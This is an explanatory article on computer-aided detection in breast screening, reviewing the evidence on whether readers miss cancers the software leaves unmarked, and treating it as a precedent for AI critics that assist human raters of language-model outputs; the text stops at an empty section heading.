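# Computer-aided detection in mammography as a precedent for reviewing with AI critics

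## What are computer-aided detection and AI critics?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a medical image where disease may be present and leaves the decision about the patient to the person reading the image. It became routine in breast cancer screening in the United States during the 2000s, before the deep learning used in today's image-reading AI. An AI critic is a language model that does a comparable job for text and computer code. It writes comments on the flaws in another model's output so that the person judging the output can find them more easily.

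Both aids draw attention to some places and not others. For more than twenty years, mammography researchers have studied whether readers who use such an aid look less carefully at what it doesn't point out. Their work has involved hundreds of readers and very large numbers of patients. Research on AI critics is recent and there is much less of it, which is why the older field is of interest as a precedent.

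### Reading a screening mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray picture of the breast. Screening mammograms are for women with no sign of disease and usually consist of two pictures of each breast, according to the US National Cancer Institute. The two standard views are the craniocaudal, taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique, taken at an angle from the side (UCLA Health, *Positioning and Technique*). Two views show more of the tissue than one. One woman's examination, called a "case", therefore usually has four images.

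The reader, usually a radiologist but in Britain sometimes a specially trained radiographer, examines the four images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. American radiologists record the result on a standard scale. According to the National Cancer Institute, category 0 means more imaging is needed, 1 and 2 mean a negative or harmless result, 3 means probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer. Researchers reduce this scale to positive or negative. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, counted categories 0, 4 and 5 as positive, and category 3 only where the radiologist recommended immediate follow-up.

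Cancer is rare among women screened. Lehman and colleagues use a figure of 4 to 5 detected cancers per 1,000 women. More recent American rates are slightly higher. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports 5.3 per 1,000 for digital mammography between 2011 and 2018, and 5.8 for tomosynthesis, a newer technique that images the breast in layers. At these rates, a reader who reviews fifty cases in a session will usually see no cancers.

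### What the software does

CAD searches a digital copy of the mammogram for patterns that resemble cancer and displays the copy with those patterns marked. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system that marks a mass with an asterisk, microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium that can accompany cancer) with a triangle, and both together with a four-pointed star. The system's marks are larger when the algorithm computes a higher likelihood of malignancy.

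A CAD mark only shows the reader where to look. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, a group of engineers and psychologists in London, stress that CAD is not a diagnostic tool. The reader has to classify the marked feature and then decide whether to recall the patient. The software is meant to catch oversights, which are lesions that the reader would have judged correctly but did not notice.

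R2 ImageChecker led the market in the early years. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites earlier evaluations in which the software marked around 90% of cancers and put an average of 2.06 marks on each case. At that rate, screening a thousand women would produce some 2,000 marks. Perhaps five of the women would have a cancer for the software to find, so well over 99% of the marks would fall on healthy tissue. In the test sets of a British trial that Alberdi and colleagues drew on, the software left only 23% to 41% of the healthy cases unmarked. Readers learn to dismiss most marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which the radiologist rejected 97.4% of them.

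Manufacturers can adjust the threshold at which the algorithm places a mark. Lowering it catches more cancers but also puts more false marks on healthy images. Performance also differs by type of lesion. According to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, CAD catches 98% to 99% of malignant microcalcifications but only 75% to 89% of cancers that appear in other forms, such as masses and tissue distortions, and in some cases as few as 50%. Only 15% to 20% of the cancers found at screening appear as microcalcifications, so nearly all the cancers CAD leaves unmarked appear as masses or other soft, ill-defined signs.

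Alberdi and colleagues distinguish two ways the software can leave a cancer unmarked. It may put no marks on the mammogram, or it may mark only places without cancer. A mammogram with no marks looks to the reader as if the software found nothing suspicious, while misplaced marks send the reader to inspect the wrong spot.

### When the reader sees the marks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker to bring regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading, according to the entry dated June 26, 1998, in its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. In this second-reader use, the radiologist searches alone and forms a judgement, then switches on the marks and goes back to anything overlooked. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds a second rule, that radiologists must not drop a suspicious finding of their own because the software failed to mark it. If readers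 follow both rules, the marks can only add to what they would have found anyway. But the first rule depends on the reader's discipline, since someone who knows the marks are coming can rush the first look.

In concurrent use, the marks are visible from the start, so the radiologist never searches the mammogram without them. The FDA's guidance for makers of detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists the choice between concurrent use and use after an unaided search among the factors that may affect clinical performance. Other factors include the number, size and shape of the marks, and the user's knowledge of what the software can detect.

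### How CAD spread

The argument for CAD software rested on cancers that radiologists had overlooked. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut the misses by 77%. That estimate assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark and still search as well as they did without the software.

Radiologists were slow to adopt CAD after it was approved, and by 2001 they were using it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to Lehman and colleagues. In 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, raised its payment for readings with CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless found no gain in accuracy from it.

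The same paper estimates the cost at over $400 million a year. It starts from an FDA estimate of 38.8 million mammograms a year, about 80% of them for screening. In the registries that supplied the data, 83% of screening examinations in 2012 were digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD. If the registries are typical of the country, that makes nearly 26 million readings with CAD a year. Medicare paid roughly $7 for each reading and many private insurers paid over $20, so an average payment between $15 and $16 would bring the total to over $400 million.

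### Measuring a reader

Because cancer is so rare, we can learn almost nothing about a reader from the percentage of their decisions that are correct. We can see why in the counts from Onega and colleagues, who followed up 1.84 million digital screening mammograms for a year each.

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9,822 | 179,730 | 189,552 |
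| Not recalled | 1,390 | 1,652,649 | 1,654,039 |
| Total | 11,212 | 1,832,379 | 1,843,591 |

A reader who recalled nobody would have been right in 99.4% of these cases but would have missed every cancer. Researchers therefore measure accuracy separately for each column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, here 9,822 out of 11,212, or 87.6%. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly passes, here 1,652,649 out of 1,832,379, or 90.2%. Even with both figures near 90%, only about one in nineteen recalled women had cancer. Readers missed 1,390 cancers (lower left cell), though some may have been invisible on the images. Many of the missed cancers are later found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

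Sensitivity and specificity have different meanings when they describe the software. Its sensitivity is the share of cancers that it marks in the right place, and its specificity is the share of healthy cases on which it puts no mark. A CAD system with 90% sensitivity is therefore not "better" than a reader with 87.6%, because the system marks other places as well as cancers and makes no decision about the case.

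Sensitivity and specificity move together when a reader becomes more cautious or less so, and it helps to separate that from skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks where people look for faint targets, does so with two quantities. Suppose that every case gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer. Healthy cases form one bell curve along this scale and cancers form another, further to the right, and the curves overlap. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d-prime (d′), a measure of how well the reader can tell the two apart. The criterion (c) is the point on the scale above which the reader recalls. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and on the assumption that both curves are equally wide,

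d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

A c of zero lies halfway between the two centres, and a higher c means that the reader requires more evidence before recalling a woman. The counts in the table give a d′ of about 2.45 and a c of about 0.07. If the same reader becomes stricter and c rises to 0.5 while d′ stays the same, sensitivity falls to 77% and the share of healthy women recalled falls from 10% to 4%. The reader misses more cancers despite being just as able to distinguish women with cancer from healthy women. This example is only an illustration, because the counts pool the work of hundreds of radiologists. An aid may change either d′ or c, and we cannot tell which has changed from a fall in sensitivity alone.

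### Raters and AI critics

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to judge what the models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train such models, the model produces several answers to a request and raters score or rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' judgements. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. A rater who overlooks a flaw in effect approves it. If raters regularly overlook the same kind of flaw, training does not penalize it and may even encourage it.

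The work is hard and gets harder as the models improve. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code and look things up in manuals, and took around fifty minutes to review one example.

To help them, the OpenAI team trained a critic, CriticGPT. It receives a question and a model's answer and returns a critique, which is a set of comments that are each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a certain safe folder. The answer checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name, and the critic commented on that line that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link.

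CriticGPT has a setting that works something like the threshold of a CAD system. For each answer, the program samples 28 critiques and ranks them by the reward model's score plus a bonus for each highlighted passage. A larger bonus yields longer critiques, which identify more real problems but also contain more trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs. The usual setting produced four highlighted passages on average. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic caught more deliberately planted bugs than the contractors did.

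The contractors who worked with the critic received a review form already filled in with its comments. They could keep, delete or reword these comments and add their own. In mammography, this is called concurrent use. The other parts of the two systems correspond as follows.

| Mammography with CAD | Rating with an AI critic |
|---|---|
| The images of one case | The model's output |
| Lesion | Flaw |
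| Reader, who decides on recall | Rater, who scores or ranks the output |
| Mark | Comment on a quoted passage |
| False mark | Comment on a flaw that does not exist |
| Unmarked cancer | Unflagged flaw |

The analogy between CAD and AI critics is weakest when it compares a CAD mark to a critic's comment. The comment explains what is supposedly wrong, so it includes part of the diagnosis that CAD leaves to the radiologist.

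The last row is the relevant one for judging whether the software harms readers' attention. The harm, if any, is the difference between how often readers catch unmarked cancers with the software running and how often they catch those same cancers without it. A missed unmarked cancer is not enough to show harm, because the algorithm and the reader may both miss a very faint lesion.

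## Do readers miss more of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked?

In a British trial that ran from January 2001 to July 2002, fifty readers judged the same mammograms with and without CAD marks. On average, the marks made no difference to their accuracy. Paul Taylor and colleagues, who organized the trial, wanted to know whether the software was worth using in the national screening programme, where two people commonly read each mammogram. One hope was that a radiographer with CAD could replace the second radiologist. The team first published its results in 2004. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) summarizes them together with a follow-up experiment.

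Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians judged 180 cases, 60 of which had cancer. Routine screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists, after reviewing the old films, classed as missed by the original readers. Each reader read all the cases twice, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Readers had the films on a standard viewer and a paper printout of the same images, which carried the CAD marks in the CAD session. The researchers told readers to look at the films in the normal way first, so CAD served as a second reader, but they relied on readers to follow the instruction.

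The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% in both conditions, and specificity was also nearly the same. For the follow-up experiment, Taylor and colleagues chose 120 cases that favoured the software. Each of the 44 cancers in this set had previously been missed by a reader, and they gave preference to cancers that CAD had marked. Sensitivity among the 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%. The confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4, so even with these cases the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

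An average effect of zero could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that they caught more of the marked cancers but missed more of the unmarked ones, and the two effects cancelled out. To find out which, researchers have to count the unmarked cancers separately, and the main trial had only about 15 of them.

### A test set full of unmarked cancers

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of cases in which the software had failed much more often. The makers of ImageChecker supplied 60 cases from the collection they had used to train the algorithm, and 30 of these had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly and 11 only in the wrong place, and it had put no mark on the images of the other 9. It had therefore left two-thirds of the cancers (20 of 30) unmarked. The abstract gives the share as 50%, which conflicts with the paper's table and text. The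 table is more likely to be right, because its counts reproduce the overall sensitivity reported in the paper.

The researchers wanted readers to think the new set continued the trial, so they gave it 60 cases, the same as each batch in the trial, and about as many correctly marked cancers as readers had seen before. Twenty readers from the trial judged the set once, with marks, and caught 52% of the cancers. In the trial, readers with marks had caught 76%.

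The study had no comparison group at first, because the researchers only wanted to estimate how often readers make mistakes when the software does. The low figure could have meant that the missing marks misled the readers, or that the new cancers were hard to see. So the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without marks. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group. Its first three rows sort the cancers by the software's output, which the second group never saw.

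| | With marks (20 readers) | Without marks (19 other readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers on images with no mark (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy cases (specificity) | 90% | 86% |

The gaps are statistically significant for both kinds of unmarked cancer and for overall sensitivity, but not for correctly marked cancers or for specificity. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, a 2005 conference abstract by the same team (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues), gives different numbers for the cancers with no mark, 46% with CAD and 88% without. In the 2004 paper, 46% and 88% are the unaided group's results on unmarked cancers and unmarked healthy cases, so the abstract probably contains a copying error.

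Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see on a mammogram. To check, the researchers gave six of the most experienced unaided readers the location and type of each of the 30 cancers and asked them to look again. For five of the cancers, at least two of these readers could see nothing even with a magnifying glass. The researchers concluded that six cancers were probably invisible, four on images with no mark and two on images with marks only in the wrong place. Excluding those six cancers, sensitivity was 61% for aided readers and 73% for unaided readers. It was 33% and 54% for cancers on images with no mark, and 55% and 67% for those with misplaced marks. All three differences remained significant.

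The recount leaves only five cancers on images with no mark. Among the original nine, the twenty readers with CAD made about 38 correct decisions out of 180, and 16 of the 38 were on a single case. The significance tests compare readers with other readers, so they are good evidence that another group of readers would do badly on these films, but five cancers are too few to estimate how large the loss would be on other films.

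### How comparable were the two groups?

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The group with marks included twelve radiologists and the group without included six, so the unaided readers were not obviously better qualified. The unaided group also worked with a blank diagram of the breasts instead of a printout of the mammogram.

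Readers with CAD missed 19% of the cancers that the software marked correctly, while readers without it missed 10%. If the marks had been the only difference between the groups, the readers with CAD should have done at least as well. With ten cancers this could be chance, but it could also mean that the CAD group was weaker or more reluctant to recall in general. Such a difference could account for most of the gap on cancers with misplaced marks. It would explain less of the gap on images with no mark, which is by far the largest.

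Readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women, so part of the loss may come from a stricter criterion. From the overall figures in the table, discrimination (d′) is about 1.33 with marks and 1.55 without, and strictness (c) is about 0.62 with marks and 0.31 without. If the unaided readers had been strict enough to correctly clear 90% of the healthy cases, with the same d′, they would have caught about 60% of the cancers instead of 68%. By this rough calculation, greater strictness accounts for about half of the 16-point gap and poorer discrimination for the rest.

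The high share of cancers makes the results harder to apply to screening, where cancer is rare, but it does not explain the gap between the groups, since both saw the same films. A more specific problem is that nobody told the readers with CAD that the software was now missing two-thirds of the cancers, up from about a quarter in the trial where they had learned to work with it.

Several of the readers did not notice the change. Alberdi and colleagues sent them a questionnaire afterwards, but only 10 of the 20 returned it. Of those 10, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier. Five found the marks more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

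Those five were probably right that there were fewer false marks. The authors report that the software's specificity on the new set was 27%, similar to the trial, but their table shows that it left 18 of the 30 healthy cases (60%) unmarked. Readers therefore saw 27 unmarked cases, nine of them with cancer. In each batch of the trial, they had seen between 7 and 13 unmarked cases, with cancer in only one or two. The experiment measured what happens when an aid becomes much less reliable and its users don't know. Readers who knew its true miss rate might have trusted an unmarked image less. But in routine screening nearly all unmarked images are healthy, so readers there have even more reason to trust them.

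### The same readers with and without marks

The trial itself allows a fairer comparison, because each of the fifty readers judged every case with and without the software. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed its data, grouping the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly. On cancers without a correct mark, readers were wrong 57.1% of the time unaided and 59.4% with CAD. On correctly marked cancers, they were wrong 14.0% of the time unaided and 12.4% with CAD. Neither difference was statistically significant.

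The only significant difference was on healthy cases with no marks. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these women when they worked unaided and 9.7% when they could see that the software had marked nothing. Readers evidently responded to the absence of marks, and this improved their decisions on healthy cases.

The same paper contains an analysis of the decisions that readers changed between their two sessions. Experts often change their minds about a mammogram on a second look, so some decisions would have changed anyway. But if all the changes were random, their direction would not depend on whether the software had marked the cancer. On correctly marked cancers, 147 decisions were better with CAD and 113 were worse. On unmarked cancers, 73 were better and 89 were worse. The odds that a changed decision was worse were therefore 1.58 times as high on unmarked cancers as on marked ones, a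 significant difference (p = 0.027). This is good evidence that the marks influenced readers, though the result for unmarked cancers alone, 89 against 73, could easily be chance.

We cannot tell from a decision to recall which part of the image worried the reader. But the readers had also drawn the position of every suspicious spot on paper forms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, entered 2,889 of these forms into a database and compared them with the real locations of the cancers. In about 13.5% of recalls, the reader had not picked out the cancer, or had not picked it out as the most suspicious place on the mammogram. These recalls look correct in a count of cases, and they were equally common with and without CAD.

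The 2008 analysis covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader failed to recall. An expert radiologist identified 82 signs of malignancy on these mammograms, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them. With CAD, readers noted the correctly marked signs 1.6 percentage points more often than they did unaided, and the other signs 4.7 points less often. Both changes were significant, and they roughly cancelled out across all 82 signs. The authors describe the results as preliminary, and only one expert decided where the cancers were. Even so, this is better evidence of a real loss than the comparison of two separate groups, because the readers and the films were the same in both conditions.

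An American experiment had already found a similar pattern. Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. The cases, chosen from more than 56,000 screening mammograms, included 114 women who developed cancer within a year, 113 who developed it in the second year, and 114 who stayed free of cancer for two years. For cancers that appeared within a year, overall sensitivity was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, according to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*.

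Again, the average hid a difference between marked and unmarked cancers. CAD barely changed sensitivity for visible lesions that the software had marked (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it), but sensitivity for visible lesions left unmarked fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. With CAD, the radiologists therefore missed about one in five of the unmarked cancers that they would otherwise have caught. The effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked lesions, and cancers from the second year showed a similar pattern. Because the lesions were visible, Taplin's result is less open to the objection that nobody could have seen the cancers.

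The following table compares the three experiments on unmarked cancers only.

| | Same readers in both conditions? | Caught without CAD | Caught with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New British set, no mark (invisible cancers excluded) | No | 54% | 33% |
| New British set, misplaced marks (invisible cancers excluded) | No | 67% | 55% |
| Taplin's radiologists, visible lesions | Yes | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| British trial, both kinds of unmarked cancer | Yes | 42.9% | 40.6% |

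The losses are much smaller when the same people read with and without marks. For a typical reader, a loss of two to seven percentage points on unmarked cancers is therefore a more credible estimate than the loss of about twenty in the first row. But most of the unmarked cancers in the British trial had marks elsewhere on the images, so we learn little from it about images with no marks. The loss on those could be larger than two points.

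All these experiments are weakened by the software's tendency to leave the more difficult cancers unmarked. A reader's decision on a difficult cancer could easily go either way, so any influence on the reader will have more effect there. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the marks and showing the same cancer with a mark in one reading and without one in another. Bin Zheng and colleagues took a similar approach in experiments published in 2001 and 2004, in which they varied the accuracy of the marks. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues judged that the 2001 results strongly suggested incorrect marks bias readers.

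### Weaker and stronger readers

Povyakalo and colleagues also asked whether CAD affects more and less skilled readers differently. Using the British trial again, they measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity without CAD, minus 1. A reader who recalls healthy women as often as women with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The fifty readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. From skill and difficulty, they estimated the probability that a given reader would recall a given cancer with and without CAD's marks, and took the difference as the effect of CAD.

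From a plot of the estimates, the researchers chose to divide the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. They then compared the readers' actual decisions with and without CAD. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the 6 most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked only 4 of those 15.

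The second of these results, though large, depends on very few decisions. Six readers judging 15 cancers make 90 decisions in each condition, so 14.5 points amounts to about 13 decisions. The researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing the data and call their analysis exploratory. Taylor's team had found no evidence in the same trial that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

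Luck is another possible explanation. Readers with the highest scores in one session were probably somewhat lucky, and they will tend to do worse in another session with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because they found no significant correlation between the skill scores and sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so their argument is not very convincing.

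The 2008 analysis of individual lesions handles the problem better. Alberdi and colleagues calculated skill from both sessions together, so that good luck in the unaided session alone could not put a reader in the top group. The best 10% to 20% of readers still did worse with CAD on moderately difficult lesions, but the software had marked these lesions correctly. The 2013 analysis does not show which cancers accounted for the loss, since the researchers found no significant effect when they analysed correctly marked cancers and the others separately. CAD may well hinder some strong readers, but we cannot conclude that this is because they rely on the marks to find cancers.

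### Experiments that found no harm

In some experiments, readers with CAD recalled more women both with and without cancer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test with earlier mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. Where the cancer had left only minimal signs, readers recalled 22.3% of the cases in conventional reading and 30.7% with CAD. But their recalls of healthy women also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.2 in both conditions, so the readers had become more willing to recall but no better at telling the cases apart. Readers who recall more readily may catch more cancers even where the software has put no mark. In Alberdi's 2004 experiment, readers with CAD were less willing to recall than the comparison group, which may be one reason why the two experiments had opposite results.

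Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, found that CAD had hardly any influence on radiologists' accuracy. They tested two commercial systems, one with 14 radiologists and the other with 15, and gave each group 300 cases, half of them with cancer. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. A reader who guesses scores 0.5. For both systems, the average AUC was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it. There was no significant change in AUC, sensitivity or specificity with either system. The radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the marks, although Health Imaging reports that the systems affected some individual readers.

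The order of the readings limits what we can learn from this experiment. Cole's radiologists judged each case first without CAD and then with it, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*. They could still change a recorded judgement after seeing the marks, but they seldom did. If radiologists search less carefully because they know that marks will follow, their first reading suffers too. That reading was the unaided baseline, so the experiment could not have detected such a loss. Cole and colleagues also give averages over all cancers, and the averages in the British trial and Taplin's experiment showed no loss either.

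In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues argue more directly that missing marks do no harm. Eight British readers used CAD to review about 10,000 old screening mammograms, among which cancers were rare, as they are in ordinary screening. The readers had trained with the software for two months on practice sets in which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing false marks. For each case, they had to write down their own findings before viewing the marks.

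The readers recalled 97 of the 119 cancers that the software had marked correctly (82%), but only 29 of the 193 that it had not (15%). In 21 of those 29 cases, the two people who originally read the mammogram had missed the cancer. Gilbert and colleagues take the 29 recalls as proof that missing marks did not mislead the readers. An earlier analysis, *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour* (Gilbert, McGee and colleagues, 2005), had already concluded that readers were "not adversely influenced" when the software left an abnormality unmarked.

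These 29 recalls show that readers with CAD can catch unmarked cancers, but we cannot tell from them whether CAD did harm. The eight readers did not read the films without the software, and without it they might have recalled 29 of the 193 cancers, or 40. The 15% figure may be low because many of the cancers were not visible on the old films, since doctors diagnosed almost all of them after the screening round in question, some of them years later.

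## Did the software make screening more accurate in practice?

Most of the experiments used sets of mammograms with far more cancers than ordinary screening, and the readers' decisions didn't affect any patient's care. To measure CAD's effect in actual screening, researchers need the records of hundreds of thousands of women. Three large American studies of such records found no overall gain in accuracy. Several smaller studies and a British randomized trial were more favourable, largely because they compared CAD with a different baseline.

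### The first facilities to adopt CAD

In April 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries so researchers can see which women developed cancer in the year after a screen. According to the US National Institutes of Health news release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), the team examined 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women who attended 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, and their results changed as follows.

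| Seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | No |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% | Yes |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | No |

*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reports that the biopsy rate also rose by 19.7%. Radiologists clearly recalled more healthy women after their facility installed CAD. It is uncertain whether they caught more of the cancers, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 77% to 89%. The figures in the table give a d′ of about 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, so the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at distinguishing those with cancer from those without it.

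Fenton's team also compared accuracy across all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. The area under the curve (AUC) was significantly lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919).

The mix of cancers changed too. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. Total detection hardly changed, so detection of invasive cancer must have fallen, from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, though this could easily be chance. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive, so finding more of it was a benefit. Fenton was much less certain. He said that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that nobody would ever diagnose them, and that regular mammography without CAD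 might catch others at an early invasive stage.

Other supporters of CAD objected to the comparison. They said that the radiologists who used CAD had less experience of mammography and were still learning to use the software, and that the women at the facilities without CAD were older, had denser breasts and attended less regularly. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports that the study's radiologists had read an average of only 821 mammograms with CAD.

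Fenton replied that the seven facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average. Leaving out the first three months made no real difference to the results, and he found no evidence that the effects faded with time. This reasonably answers the concern about the learning curve. The differences between facilities are a more serious problem for the AUC comparison, but they matter much less for the fall in specificity, which happened within the same seven facilities.

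### A larger study of film mammograms

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) studied the question again in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms, nearly four times as many as before, taken between 1998 and 2006. The mammograms came from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months.

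The team reported its results as odds ratios. If radiologists catch a share p of the cancers, the odds of catching one are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means radiologists did worse with CAD.

| | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 1.06 | 0.84 to 1.33 |
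| Sensitivity, invasive cancers | 0.96 | 0.75 to 1.24 |
| Sensitivity, DCIS | 1.55 | 0.83 to 2.91 |

These data clearly show that specificity fell with CAD. Fenton's team estimated that the typical false-positive rate rose from 8% before CAD to 9% afterwards. The data are consistent with either a modest rise or a modest fall in sensitivity. For example, if radiologists caught 80% of cancers without CAD, the interval for all cancers would put sensitivity with CAD between 77% and 84%.

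One of the critics in 2007, the radiologist Tommy Cupples, said that a study of CAD was of little clinical use unless it measured the size and stage of the cancers. The 2011 study measured both. The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small* (2011) gives an odds ratio of 0.97 for finding an invasive cancer at stage I and 0.92 for finding one of 15 millimetres or less. Neither differs significantly from 1, so the study showed no sign that radiologists with CAD found invasive cancers earlier.

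The study also shows that a simple comparison of two periods can mislead. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reproduces the unadjusted figures, in which detection fell significantly, from 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 3.2 afterwards. The team then adjusted for the women's age, breast density, hormone therapy and time since the last mammogram, and for the registry and the period. The adjusted odds ratio for detection was 1.01, which means almost no difference.

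Fenton and colleagues had no record of which mammograms radiologists read with CAD, so they assumed that radiologists used it on every mammogram once a facility had installed it. If radiologists read some without it, the estimated effects would be too small. The study is also not independent of the 2007 one, because it draws on the same consortium and includes the years and states that the earlier study covered.

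### Digital mammograms

Both of Fenton's studies used film, which a technician had to scan before the software could analyse it. Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 323,973 women. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. Within a year of screening, 3,159 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer.

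| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

After adjustment, only the difference in DCIS was significant. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.10. Since sensitivity without CAD was 87.3%, this puts sensitivity with CAD between about 80% and 88%. The result is therefore compatible with a substantial loss of sensitivity but only a very small gain. Among the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, accuracy was significantly lower with CAD (0.84 against 0.88 on a measure similar to AUC).

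Inexperience with CAD is unlikely to explain these results, because Lehman and colleagues found no differences in performance when they left out each radiologist's first year with it. Specificity fell in Fenton's studies but not in this one, and the reason is unclear. The newer software may have put fewer false marks on healthy images, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss them.

Of the mammograms read with CAD, 83% were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, but they had no breast density data for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD. Since radiologists miss more cancers in dense breasts, an unrecorded difference in density could account for a gap of two percentage points.

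### Radiologists who read both ways

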